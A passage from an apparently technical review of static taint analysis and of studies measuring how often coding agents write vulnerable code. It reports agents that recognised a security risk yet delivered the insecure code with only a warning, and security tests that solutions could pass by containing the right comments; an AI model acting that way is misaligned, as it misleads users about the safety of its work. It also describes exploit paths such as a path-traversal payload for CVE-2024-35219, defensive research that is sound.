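After `fill(task, name)`, the attacker's text is in `task.cmd`. To find this flow, the analyser needs pointer analysis to connect `job` with `task`.

Horwitz and colleagues offer two ways to use the results of pointer analysis. One is to make a separate copy of the function for every combination of names that may refer to the same data. This gives precise slices, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The other is to keep one copy and add an edge wherever two names might refer to the same data. This takes less computation but brings irrelevant statements into the slice.

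Errors in the pointer analysis carry over to the taint analysis. If the pointer analysis fails to connect `job` and `task`, the taint analysis misses the flow. If it connects every `job` object in the program, untrusted text in one appears to be in all of them.

### Models of library functions

Most of the code a program runs comes from libraries. Even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, 2026). Precise analysis of a large application with its libraries can take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory, and sometimes a library's source code isn't available.

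Analysers therefore use models. A taint model lists which inputs of a library function can make which outputs untrusted, as a set of summary edges would. Kishor and colleagues give the example of a Go function that parses data and writes it to a log. The function's code may be thousands of statements long, but the model needs only one entry, from the data to the log. A model is sound if it includes every flow that can occur.

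When a library function has no model, Horwitz and colleagues assume that every input affects every output, much as Weiser did. Joern's newer data-flow engine also errs on the side of reporting too many flows. Baker Effendi and Dreyer explain in *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) that writing models by hand for a large collection of libraries is impractical. They let users add models later without repeating the whole calculation.

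The opposite error, wrongly treating a library function as a sanitizer, removes real flows from the results and is harder to notice. *WhyFlow* (2025) describes a developer who suspects that the analyser has made this error, and reports that users of CodeQL and similar tools struggle to find out why an expected flow is missing.

LLMs can now write many of these models. Kishor and colleagues had an LLM draft 97 models for six Go codebases and used a separate algorithm to check each draft. The algorithm lists the flows that a draft leaves out and tries to prove that they can't occur. For example, if a function never changes the memory that a parameter refers to, no data can flow into that parameter. The algorithm proved the drafts sound for 93% of the methods they covered. With these models, an existing taint analysis could prove nine security properties that it had previously run out of time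 to prove.

The proofs hold only if the program avoids unsafe memory operations and reflection, a technique by which running code looks up other code. They also do not cover cases where untrusted data only determines which of several fixed values a function returns. Every change to the application requires checking the models again, which is inconvenient if agents change it many times a day.

### A flow of 28 steps

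OpenAPI Generator is a popular tool that writes program code from a description of a web interface. In 2024, the analyser SonarQube Cloud found a serious flaw in its online version. Schiller, in *The Power of Taint Analysis*, a post on the website of the analyser's maker, Sonar, follows the untrusted data through 28 steps. The main ones are:

1. A user sends a web request, and the framework turns its body into a `GeneratorInput` object. This is the source.
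2. `Generator.generate()` reads the option `outputFolder` from that object and adds it to the path of a temporary folder.
3. The same function puts the path in a list of files and passes the list to `compressFiles()` in another class, `ZipUtil`.
4. `compressFiles()` goes through the list and passes each folder to `addFolderToZip()`.
5. The path ends up in a call to `listFiles()`, the sink, which lists the folder's contents so that the program can put them in a downloadable archive.

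Nothing checks that the path stays inside the temporary folder. An attacker could set `outputFolder` to `../../../../home/user/.ssh` and download the user's private keys. After preparing the download, the server would delete the parent folder, `/home/user`, and everything in it.

The flaw is listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2024-35219. NVD's *CVE-2024-35219 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as CWE-22, path traversal. Our example program still has this weakness if `shlex.quote()` is the only repair. OSV's *CVE-2024-35219* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10. Version 7.6.0 fixed the problem by ignoring the option.

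`ZipUtil` looks harmless by itself, since its purpose is to put a folder in an archive. Seeing the danger requires connecting `ZipUtil` to the web request several calls earlier. To do this, an analyser has to recognise the annotation `@RequestBody` as a source and follow the text through a table of options, a `File` object and a list. It also needs every call edge along the way.

### Missing calls

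The call graph records which functions can call which others. For the example program it is easy to build, because each call names its function directly. Python and JavaScript also have many indirect ways to call a function:

| Feature | Example | What the analyser has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| dynamic dispatch | `job.run(cmd)` | which class `job` belongs to |
| callback | `Thread(target=run, args=(cmd,))` | that the library will call `run()` later |
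| decorator | `@retry` above `def run(cmd)` | that `run` may now refer to a wrapper, which calls the original through a variable |
| framework routing | `app.get("/export", handler)` in JavaScript | that the framework calls `handler` when a request arrives |

If line 10 started `run()` in a thread and the analyser had no model of threads, no edge would lead from line 10 to line 1. The search would find no path to the shell and report nothing. Routing can make the analyser miss even more, because no code in the project calls a web handler like `export()`. An analysis that starts at the main program never reaches line 6 unless somebody has specified which functions the framework calls.

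When it is unclear which function a call will reach, practical tools try to narrow the possibilities. They could safely assume that the call may reach any function, but in a program with many such calls, untrusted data would then seem to go almost everywhere. *PyCG* (2021) presents a tool of the same name that narrows the possibilities by building a graph of a Python program's assignments. If a program contains `action = run` and later calls `action(cmd)`, the graph shows that `action` may refer to `run`.

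To measure how many calls such a tool misses, researchers run the program and compare the calls they observe with the static call graph. In *DyPyBench* (2024), a comparison over 39 Python projects, PyCG's graphs had a recall of 49%, meaning they contained 49% of the observed edges. Most of the missing edges were calls on built-in types such as lists, which an analyser can handle with models, so the low recall matters less for taint analysis than it might seem. *NoCFG* (2021) reports a recall of 89% for a different tool on other Python projects, with reflection causing some of the missed calls. These figures don't show which tool is better, because they come from different programs.

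JavaScript call graphs often miss edges where an expression like `handlers[action](cmd)` looks up a function by a name computed at run time. Chakraborty (2022) found in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* that such lookups were the most common cause of missing edges in the web applications studied, which were built on frameworks. Other causes varied in importance from one application to another.

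An analyser is more likely to miss a call edge in a longer flow. If it finds 90% of call edges and its misses are independent, it finds all the edges in a chain of five calls only 59% of the time. Real misses aren't independent, and a single missed edge can cut off a large part of a program from the analysis.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) give an extreme case in *When Static Reachability Says No*. They took call edges from Joern for two Python command-line programs, listed the functions that seemed unreachable from the programs' starting points, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, 113 of the 123 "unreachable" functions ran, and in Sublist3r, 19 of 24 did. Adding four missing edges to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

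Most of the missing calls went through classes, functions or objects that the program passed around as values, or did not appear explicitly in the code. A Python `with` block, for instance, runs one function when it starts and another when it ends without naming either. The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's graph disagreed with one made by hand, so the error rates are probably much higher than usual. Even so, the result suggests that using a call graph to dismiss alarms is risky. Semgrep had raised six security alarms in the two programs, and the call graph marked five of them as unreachable, although all five were in functions that ran.

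## How is a vulnerability written as a query on a code property graph?

The dependence graphs of the example contain a path from the web request on line 6 to line 2, but the path alone doesn't show that line 2 starts a shell. That information is in the syntax tree, where the call to `subprocess.run` has the argument `shell=True`. The control-flow graph shows whether a check comes before or after the command. In *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014) merged the syntax tree, control-flow graph and dependence graphs into a code property graph (CPG), so that a single query can use them all.

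### One graph from three

A property graph is a common storage format in graph databases. It consists of nodes and directed edges, written *G* = (*V*, *E*, λ, μ):

- *V* is the set of nodes and *E* the set of edges. Two nodes can have several edges between them.
- λ gives each edge a label, such as "data dependence".
- μ gives nodes and edges further properties, such as the piece of code that a node stands for.

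The syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the PDG all have a node for every statement and every condition, so they can be joined at those nodes. Only the syntax tree has additional nodes, for the parts of each statement. The CPG therefore has the nodes of the syntax tree and the edges of all three graphs:

*V* = *V*(tree), *E* = *E*(tree) ∪ *E*(control flow) ∪ *E*(PDG)

On line 8 of the example, `cmd = make_cmd(name)`, the layers look like this:

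| Layer | Edges at line 8 | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| syntax tree | down to `cmd`, the call to `make_cmd` and its argument `name` | which function the line calls, and with what |
| control-flow graph | from line 7 and to line 9 | what can run just before and after |
| PDG | from line 6, for `name`, and to line 10, for `cmd` | where the values come from and where they go |

The detail in a code property graph makes it large. *Scalable Defect Detection via Traversal on Code Graph* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Joern produces about 100 nodes and 460 edges for a ten-line C program. The paper's own tool keeps one node per statement and stores the syntax as a property of the node, which reduces the graph for the same program to about 10 nodes and 15 edges.

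### What each layer adds to a query

A query on a CPG is a traversal, a function that takes a set of nodes and returns another set. Simple traversals select nodes with a certain property, or follow edges with a certain label forwards or backwards. Longer queries chain these traversals.

A query on the syntax tree alone can find statements that look dangerous. Yamaguchi and colleagues discuss a flaw in the library libssh2, which reads a length from the network, adds 1 and reserves that much memory. If the length is the largest 32-bit number, the sum wraps round to zero, and the program copies a large amount of data into almost no space. A security researcher found this flaw with a text search for arithmetic inside memory requests. A syntax tree query can describe the pattern more exactly, but it can't show whether an outsider controls the length, so it tends to raise many false alarms.

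Data dependences supply that missing information. A query also needs control flow to find flaws that depend on the order in which statements run, such as a function that allocates memory and returns on one of its error paths without freeing it.

A query for command injection needs all three layers of the graph. Yamaguchi and colleagues define a "taint-style" flaw by a source, a sink and a set of sanitizers, each described by its syntax. A chain of data dependences must lead from the source to the sink. Each link in the chain must also have a path through the control-flow graph that neither overwrites the variable nor passes a sanitizer. One such path is enough, so a query would still report `export()` if the program sanitized the name in only one branch of an `if` statement.

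Under this definition, a check counts as a sanitizer wherever it appears on the path, even if the program ignores the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest treating any comparison with a semicolon as a sanitizer for command injection. The query would then miss a program that looks for a semicolon, logs a warning and runs the command anyway. It would also miss one that rejects semicolons but lets through `$(rm -rf /data)`, which a shell also executes.

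To see how many real flaws such queries could describe, Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted the 88 vulnerabilities reported in the Linux kernel in 2012 into 12 types:

| Layers | Types of flaw that a query can describe |
|---|---|
| syntax tree | insecure arguments |
| syntax tree and PDG | insecure arguments, missing permission checks, divisions by zero, some buffer overflows |
| syntax tree and control flow | insecure arguments, resource leaks, some uses of memory after its release |
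| all three | all of these, plus memory disclosures, the other buffer overflows, null pointers, integer overflows and integer type errors |

The syntax tree alone covers one type of flaw, which accounted for one of the 88 flaws. All three layers together cover ten types and 72 flaws, though a few uses of released memory are still too complicated to describe. The remaining 16 were race conditions, which depend on timing at run time, and design errors, which nobody can recognise without knowing what the designers intended. This part of the study measured only what a query could describe, which is an easier test than finding flaws that nobody has reported yet.

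### Eighteen new flaws in the Linux kernel

For that test, Yamaguchi and colleagues built a CPG of a newer version of the kernel, with about 1.3 million lines of code, 52 million nodes and 87 million edges. They wrote four queries and found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities:

| Query | What it looks for | New flaws |
|---|---|---|
| buffer overflow | a length from the user that decides how much data to copy, with no check | 7 |
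| memory disclosure | data copied to the user from a structure that the program has not completely filled in | 2 |
| memory mapping | code that lets a user map arbitrary physical memory | 5 |
| zero-byte allocation | a request for memory whose size an attacker can set to zero | 4 |

By the time of publication, the kernel's developers had fixed 17 of them and were working on the last.

The buffer overflow query returned 11 functions, and the researchers found seven flaws by reading them. That is little work for such a large and well-audited program. But they don't give the number of hits for the other three queries, so the total amount of checking is unknown. The number of flaws that the queries missed is also unknown.

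The query raised few false alarms partly by design. It accepts any comparison involving the length as a sanitizer, even an incorrect one. It also accepts a copy if the program used the length to allocate the destination's memory. Both rules remove false alarms but may hide real flaws.

The memory-mapping query used only the syntax tree, yet it found five of the 18 flaws. It worked because it looked for a known mistake specific to kernels.

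### Adding calls

The 2014 queries each covered only a single function, so they could not have found the flaw in the example, where the source is in `export()` and the sink is in `run()`.

*Automatic Inference of Search Patterns for Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* (Yamaguchi, Maier and colleagues, 2015) adds edges from arguments to parameters and from `return` statements back to calls, much as in a system dependence graph. It also handles functions that change their arguments, as `fill(job, name)` did in the last section. Like *EvilCoder*, its method analyses called functions before their callers. For library functions without source code, it infers which arguments they change from how programs use them. If a program often passes a variable to a function before giving the variable a value, the function probably sets that value.

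The CPG has since been extended to several languages besides C. According to Joern's *Code Property Graph*, the company ShiftLeft based a commercial analyser on it from 2017, and it came to support eight language frontends, the components that turn source code into a graph. The current format, which Yamaguchi, Lottmann and colleagues describe in *Code Property Graph Specification 1.1*, has a separate layer for calls, but its PDG layer still contains one graph per function.

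Joern connects these graphs when a query runs. In the version that Baker Effendi and Dreyer describe, the search can start at the sinks and work backwards in tasks that each cover one function. When a task reaches a parameter, new tasks start at the calls that supply it. When a task reaches the result of a call, a new task starts at the called function's `return`. Baker Effendi and Dreyer limit the depth of calls to five to keep the search from growing too large, so it may miss a source many calls away from the sink.

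### The example as a query

The following query describes the command injection in the example. It is pseudocode, loosely modelled on the query language of Liu and colleagues:

```
from    source, sink, path
where   source is a read of request.args
  and   sink is the command in subprocess.run(..., shell=True)
  and   data flows along path from source to sink
  and   path returns from each function to the call it came from
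  and   path does not go through shlex.quote()
select  source, sink, path
```

The first two conditions need only the syntax tree. They match one source, on line 6, and one sink, the variable `cmd` on line 2. The analyser then searches backwards from the sink:

1. The value of `cmd` on line 2 comes from the parameter on line 1. Two calls supply that parameter, one on line 10 and one on line 12.
2. On line 10, the value comes from line 8, where it is the result of `make_cmd(name)`.
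3. Inside `make_cmd()`, the text on line 4 contains the parameter `name` from line 3. The search entered from line 8, so it has to go back to line 8.
4. The argument on line 8 comes from line 6, which is the source. Nothing on the path calls `shlex.quote()`, so the query reports a match.
5. On line 12, the value is the result of `make_cmd("all")`. The search enters `make_cmd()` again, but this time has to go back to line 12, where it finds the fixed text `"all"` and stops.

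The query returns one path, from line 6 in `export()` to line 2. The fourth condition makes the query context-sensitive, which rules out the false alarm through `nightly()`.

The administrator test on line 9 doesn't affect the result, because the query doesn't include it. Adding permission checks to the list of sanitizers could reduce the number of alarms, but it would hide a real flaw here, since an attacker can send an administrator a malicious link.

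If an agent repairs line 8 by writing `make_cmd(shlex.quote(name))`, the data-flow path goes through the sanitizer and the query no longer matches. The query would still match a program that checks the name against a fixed list of folders, unless the query's author had included such checks as sanitizers.

### What four tools see in the example

Joern, CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit all search for known patterns, but they store programs differently and follow data over different distances.

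**Joern** stores a CPG in its own graph database. Users write queries in a Scala-based language, whose `reachableBy` step looks for data flow from a source to a sink. Joern normally works out which function each call refers to before a query runs. If it can't find a function's code, it creates an empty placeholder. In the example, `subprocess.run` would be a placeholder, while `run()` and `make_cmd()` would have complete graphs, so Joern can follow the path from line 6 to line 2.

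Joern treats a placeholder as passing untrusted data on, so without a model of `shlex.quote()` it could raise a false alarm even after the repair. Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics* explains how to write a model as a list of flows. The flow `1->-1` means that the first argument affects the result, and any flow missing from the list is treated as blocked. A model of `shlex.quote()` would therefore contain only `1->1`, so that Joern treats the original name as still untrusted but the result as safe.

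Joern's engine can also miss flows like the one from `job.cmd` to `task.cmd` because, as Baker Effendi and Dreyer acknowledge, it doesn't track when two names refer to the same object. It treats a container such as a dictionary as a single unit.

**CodeQL** turns each source file into tables in a relational database, and GitHub's *QL language specification* describes its query language as a dialect of Datalog. Datalog is a logic language whose rules can refer to themselves, which makes it well suited to finding paths. In simplified form, two rules are enough:

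```
reaches(a, b)  if  step(a, b)
reaches(a, c)  if  reaches(a, b) and step(b, c)
```

If the table `step` lists data flow from line 6 to line 8 and from line 8 to line 10, the second rule adds the fact that line 6 reaches line 10. The system applies the rules until they produce no new facts. CodeQL's actual rules are more complicated, partly because they have to match calls with returns.

CodeQL's ready-made query for command injection should report the path from line 6 to line 2. GitHub's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input* describes a related query for libraries. If a programmer published `make_cmd()` and `run()` as a library, that query could flag them before anyone had written an unsafe caller like `export()`. The query is only in CodeQL's extended query sets, so a default scan would not run it.

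CodeQL relies heavily on models of libraries. For programs in Go, it doesn't examine the source code of external packages, according to GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries*. People write some of the models and a program generates others. GitHub's *CodeQL library for Java/Kotlin* labels each model by its origin, and the label helps determine whether CodeQL uses the model or analyses the source code.

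**Semgrep** uses rules that look like the code they match. In the pattern `subprocess.run(..., shell=True)`, the three dots stand for any other arguments. The pattern matches line 2 regardless of spacing, but it does not check where the command came from.

Semgrep's taint rules can trace that flow, but only some editions follow data from one file to another. An analysis limited to one function at a time would find the source in `export()` and the sink in `run()` but not connect them. A user could work around this by declaring every call to `run()` a sink. Semgrep could then flag line 10 but not line 12, provided it assumed that `make_cmd()` passes untrusted text on.

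**Bandit**, an open-source scanner for Python, has the simplest design. It checks each file's syntax tree against a list of risky constructions. It flags line 2 because of `shell=True`, and would still flag it if someone deleted `export()` and left only the harmless `nightly()`.

| Tool | What it searches | What it can find in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Joern | code property graph | the path from line 6 to line 2 |
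| CodeQL | relational database | the path from line 6 to line 2 |
| Semgrep, across functions | syntax trees and data flow | the path from line 6 to line 2 |
| Semgrep, within one function | syntax trees and local data flow | line 2, with no link to line 6 |
| Bandit | syntax trees | line 2, with no link to line 6 |

An alarm that flags only line 2 is correct, but someone still has to work out which caller is dangerous, and that is most of the work in a project with one wrapper and 200 callers.

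### Known flaws and unfamiliar functions

Every query describes a known kind of flaw, but it can find new instances of that kind. The kernel queries, for example, found 18 flaws that nobody had reported. A query can't find kinds of flaw it doesn't describe, so the command injection query will never find a missing permission check. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *GraphEye* that methods based on such patterns can't detect unknown vulnerabilities at all, which is true only if "unknown" refers to the kind of flaw.

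The queries also do not improve with use. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviewed 55 studies and found no system that refined its analysis using engineers' decisions to dismiss or confirm alarms. A language model can write a query in place of a person, but the query still matches only the pattern it describes.

A query can miss even a well-known kind of flaw if a project uses its own functions for dangerous operations. In the example, a tool that follows calls can handle `run()` because the function's code is in the program. If `run()` instead came from a company's internal package, and the analyser had no access to its code, the shell command would be hidden and the query would find no sink unless someone declared `run()` to be one. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* recommends writing models for such custom frameworks and less common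 libraries.

An analyser can also try to infer this information. In the 2015 study, the user chooses a sink, such as the C function `memcpy`, which copies a given amount of memory. The method collects every call to that function in a project and groups the calls by where their arguments come from and which checks the program usually makes. It turns each group into a query for calls that lack the usual checks.

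Yamaguchi and colleagues applied this to a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that still contained the Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read a server's memory by sending a false length. The length came from `n2s`, an OpenSSL-specific macro that reads a number from the network, so a general list of sources would not have included it. The method inferred that `n2s` was one of the sources of lengths. The researchers recognised that attackers control this source and ran the corresponding query, which returned 7 of the 738 calls to `memcpy`, and two of these seven calls contained the Heartbleed bug.

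The method needs plenty of examples, and most of them have to be safe. In Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, the chosen sink had only 22 calls, and the method could not identify the usual check. If most of a project's code lacks a check, the method can't learn that the check is needed. Both problems could easily arise with code from an agent, which may write a new helper function, call it twice and make the same mistake both times.

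## How often is agent-written code vulnerable, and in what ways?

Estimates of how often agents write vulnerable code differ, partly because researchers detect vulnerabilities in different ways. Some attack the finished program to see whether the attack works, while others run a static analyser over the code and count its findings.

A count of an analyser's findings can't be used to test analysers. Suppose Semgrep flags 15 of 100 programs, and a study reports on that basis that 15% of the programs are vulnerable. Measured against that study, Semgrep's recall and precision are both 100% by definition, and the study doesn't count any flaw that Semgrep can't recognise.

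### Code judged by tests and attacks

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks drawn from 100 open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing what software should do and leaving the code to an agent, with little or no review. Each task starts from a vulnerability that a human developer wrote and somebody later fixed. The researchers take the project as it was just before the fix, remove the vulnerable feature and ask an agent to write it again. The request describes only what the feature should do, though the agents also get a general reminder to consider security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks for the old vulnerability.

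The most capable combination of agent and model, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. The highest rate of working and secure code among the other 11 combinations was 12.9%.

Those models are now old. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer ones on the same tasks, as a baseline for its code-repair method, FALCON. Averaged over three agent frameworks, GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 68.8% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 20.3%. The benchmark tolerates a few failing tests on some tasks, so these figures may be slightly too high.

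A more recent benchmark, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has 450 tasks in seven languages, made from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the tasks to six agents without mentioning security. The agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but Claude Fable 5, the best on security, wrote working and secure code for 25.1%. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests, but that model ranked in the middle.

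Wu and colleagues also found that many of the security tests they inherited from an earlier dataset inspected the program's text, so a solution could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. Security experts rewrote these tests so that each one attacks the running program.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on memory errors in C and C++. It traces each vulnerability back to the change that introduced it, then gives agents the same version of the project and the same requirement that the human developer had. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of 105 tasks. The scoring relies partly on static analysis, because a new Semgrep finding also disqualifies a solution, but this affected only 4.9% of solutions overall.

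Agents usually test their own code, so much of what doesn't work never reaches a gate. The more useful figure is therefore the share of working code that is insecure:

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4, average of three frameworks | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
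| SusVibes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average of three frameworks | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4, in OpenCode | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol, in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| SecureVibeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5, in SWE-agent | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |

On SusVibes, agents have become much better at writing working code, but the insecure share of that code has fallen only from about 79% to between 69% and 75%. The share is lower on SecureVibeBench, probably because that benchmark contains only memory errors, which Wu and colleagues found agents avoid more often than any other kind of flaw.

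The 70% figure doesn't apply to all agent-written code, because all three benchmarks use tasks on which a human developer had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones. Most code that agents write is less prone to such mistakes. The benchmarks also can't show that agents are worse than people, since the original developers got every task wrong. Even on these tasks, the figures could be too low, because the attacks mostly test for one known vulnerability per task and a solution that survives them may contain others.

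It is less clear whether agents write less secure code when they have more to write. On SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working and secure code for 15.4% of the tasks that involve one file but only 3.0% of those that involve more than two, though that 3.0% is a single task. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by using three task sizes for each vulnerability, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. Security stayed level or improved as the task grew. They suggest that existing code around a gap makes the agent more likely to reproduce the original, vulnerable design.

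### Flaws in deployed applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in whole applications that people had built with agents and put online, which benchmarks don't cover. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which agents had written at least 90% of the code, then searched 200 picked at random from the web applications that were online.

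Language models audited each application four times, which produced 2,125 distinct candidate vulnerabilities. Another agent checked each candidate, partly by trying harmless attacks on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the candidates that passed and kept only those that both considered exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity.

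Some of the auditing agents used static analysers, so this count isn't fully independent of static analysis, but it can also include vulnerabilities that those tools would miss. The human review makes false alarms less likely. The searches may have missed some vulnerabilities, though two outside researchers who audited 20 of the applications found no new ones.

The 91% odds that an application contains a flaw are not directly comparable to the 70% odds for a benchmark task, because the application is much larger. The median application in the full collection had 8,254 lines. Across the 200 audited applications, Deng and colleagues found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. At that rate, even a perfect gate would find no vulnerabilities in most small changes.

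### Code judged by a static analyser

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The developers had agreed to publish their session logs, which show who wrote each line. The researchers ran Semgrep on the project before and after each change and counted the new security findings in the files that had changed:

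| Who wrote the code | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| people only | 0.12 |
| people and the agent together | 0.15 |
| the agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

Agents thus produced nearly four times as many findings per line as people did. This comparison can't be made with the benchmarks, but people may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves. If agents write more web handlers, for example, they will have more chances to mishandle untrusted data. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

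Chen and colleagues checked 120 pieces of agent-written code that Semgrep had flagged in their own study and found that about half were harmless. If Semgrep is equally unreliable on human code, the fourfold ratio could still be about right, even though the absolute rates would be wrong.

The rate of 0.47 findings is close to the 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in deployed applications, but this is probably a coincidence. Many Semgrep findings may be false alarms, and many of the vulnerabilities in the deployed applications are of types that are hard to describe with a pattern.

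### Dangerous flows and missing checks

For a static analyser, the type of flaw matters as much as the number. Some flaws are flows from a source to a sink, such as the command injection in `export()` and the path traversal in OpenAPI Generator.

Kimi-K3, one of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, produced a typical flow flaw when it rebuilt a Java service that imports uploaded archives of YAML files, a common text format for data. Its code read the files with a loader that lets a file specify which objects the program creates. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the service worked, but all four attacks on it succeeded. An analyser with the right definitions could trace the path from the uploaded file (the source) to the loader (the sink).

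Other flaws consist of something absent or wrongly decided. Suppose an agent repairs the command injection in the example but drops the administrator test:

```python
def export():
    name = request.args["name"]
    cmd = make_cmd(shlex.quote(name))
    run(cmd)
```

An attacker can no longer inject shell commands, but anyone who knows the address can download the company's folders. To recognise this as a flaw, a reviewer has to know that only administrators should export folders. In a project that publishes its data, the same four lines might be right, once somebody had dealt with names like `../etc`.

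The two groups overlap somewhat, because an injection flaw also involves a missing sanitizer. But text going to a shell needs the same protection in every program, so one rule can cover them all, while the rules for who may download a folder differ from one project to the next.

Agents make many mistakes of the second sort. One deployed application in the study by Deng and colleagues had a sign-in page that looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking a password. The code had only a comment about adding password verification later. In another application, the agent wrote a check for access keys and applied it to new routes, but left 11 older handlers unprotected.

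Some missing protections are harder to notice because the code still returns correct results. In a SusVibes task, an agent rewrote the password check in Django, a popular web framework. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The secure version does extra work in that case, so that an attacker can't tell from the response time which usernames exist.

### How common each kind is

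Among the 1,186 vulnerabilities in deployed applications, the largest categories were broken access control (28.6%), injection (16.8%) and authentication failures (14.8%). Most of the rest involved problems such as weak encryption, unsafe settings and exposed secrets.

Injection is the only large category that consists mainly of flows. Path traversal is also a flow, but the standard classification puts it under broken access control, so the share of flows is somewhat higher than 16.8%. Even if every access-control flaw were a path traversal, injection and access control together would account for only 45% of the vulnerabilities in these applications, so a perfect taint analysis would probably miss more than half of them.

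This proportion may not hold for other software, because almost all the applications that Deng and colleagues collected were for the web, where user accounts and permissions are especially important. Baumann and colleagues mention path traversal, command injection and SQL injection (in which an attacker's text changes a database query) among the findings in SWE-chat. These findings would be expected from Semgrep, whose rules look for such patterns, and they are weak evidence of how many permission checks were missing.

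The benchmark by Wu and colleagues shows how well agents avoid each type when a task calls for it. The last column applies the distinction between flows and absences to their categories:

| Type of weakness | Attempts that work and are secure | Mainly a flow or an absence? |
|---|---|---|
| memory safety | 34.3% | either |
| paths and files | 24.3% | flow |
| injection | 23.9% | flow |
| unsafe loading of objects | 19.0% | flow |
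| access control | 18.3% | absence |
| input validation | 14.6% | absence |
| server-side request forgery | 2.4% | either |
| information exposure | 0.7% | absence |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Untrusted data flows to a network call, but some programs are supposed to fetch addresses that users supply, so the project has to decide which addresses to refuse.

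Agents are better at preventing unsafe data flows than at including necessary checks, though they still fail to prevent unsafe flows about three quarters of the time. Wu and colleagues think this is because some protections are part of writing code well. For example, about a third of attempts avoided command injection by passing arguments to the operating system as a list instead of as text for a shell. An agent can do this out of habit, without thinking about attackers, but it can't learn from habit which customer records a page should hide.

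### Whether agents know about the risk

Deng and colleagues tested whether agents usually know when they are writing dangerous code. If they do, a gate could simply ask them. The researchers recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities by restoring each project to its earlier state and asking an agent for the same feature. They did this three times with each of eight combinations of model, instructions and prompt. The vulnerability came back in 434 of 1,680 runs.

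In 90 of those 434 runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. Checking the agent's notes could catch some of these cases, but the notes from the other 344 runs would contain no such acknowledgement.

In 22% of cases, the same agent given the same request reproduced the vulnerability in some runs but not others. One safe result on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's next attempt will be safe.

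When the agent was told that the code should be ready for production, the rate at which vulnerabilities returned fell from 25.7% to 11.0%. A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement.

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to their tasks asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 21–25% to 37–47% for three of the four models, but hardly improved for the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the three models that improved, about half the solutions were now secure on tasks where the risk came from file paths, memory or loading objects, but the rates for information exposure and request forgery remained among the lowest. Better instructions could therefore leave fewer flaws for static analysis to catch, but a larger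 share of those flaws would depend on what a particular project is meant to allow.

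## How many flaws do the analysers find, and how many alarms are false?

The most direct way to check an analyser's results is to have people read the same code.

### Reading 1,080 programs by hand

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) started with 1,080 short programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task could easily lead to one particular weakness, such as path traversal. The model had already criticised and revised its code, because earlier work had found that this gave the most secure results. One reviewer read every program, and a second independently read one per task. Their labels matched almost perfectly on the programs both had read, and they judged 39% of all the programs vulnerable.

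CodeQL flagged about a third of the flawed programs (a recall of 0.34), and two thirds of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.67). Semgrep had higher recall (0.54) but lower precision (0.52).

The most important measure of a gate is how safe a program is once it has passed, which we can calculate from these figures. Out of 1,000 such programs, 390 would be flawed. CodeQL would flag 34% of those, or 133. Since 67% of its alarms are correct, it would raise about 198 alarms in total. It would pass the other 802 programs, of which 257 would be flawed. A program that CodeQL has passed therefore has a 32% chance of being flawed, compared with 39% before the scan.

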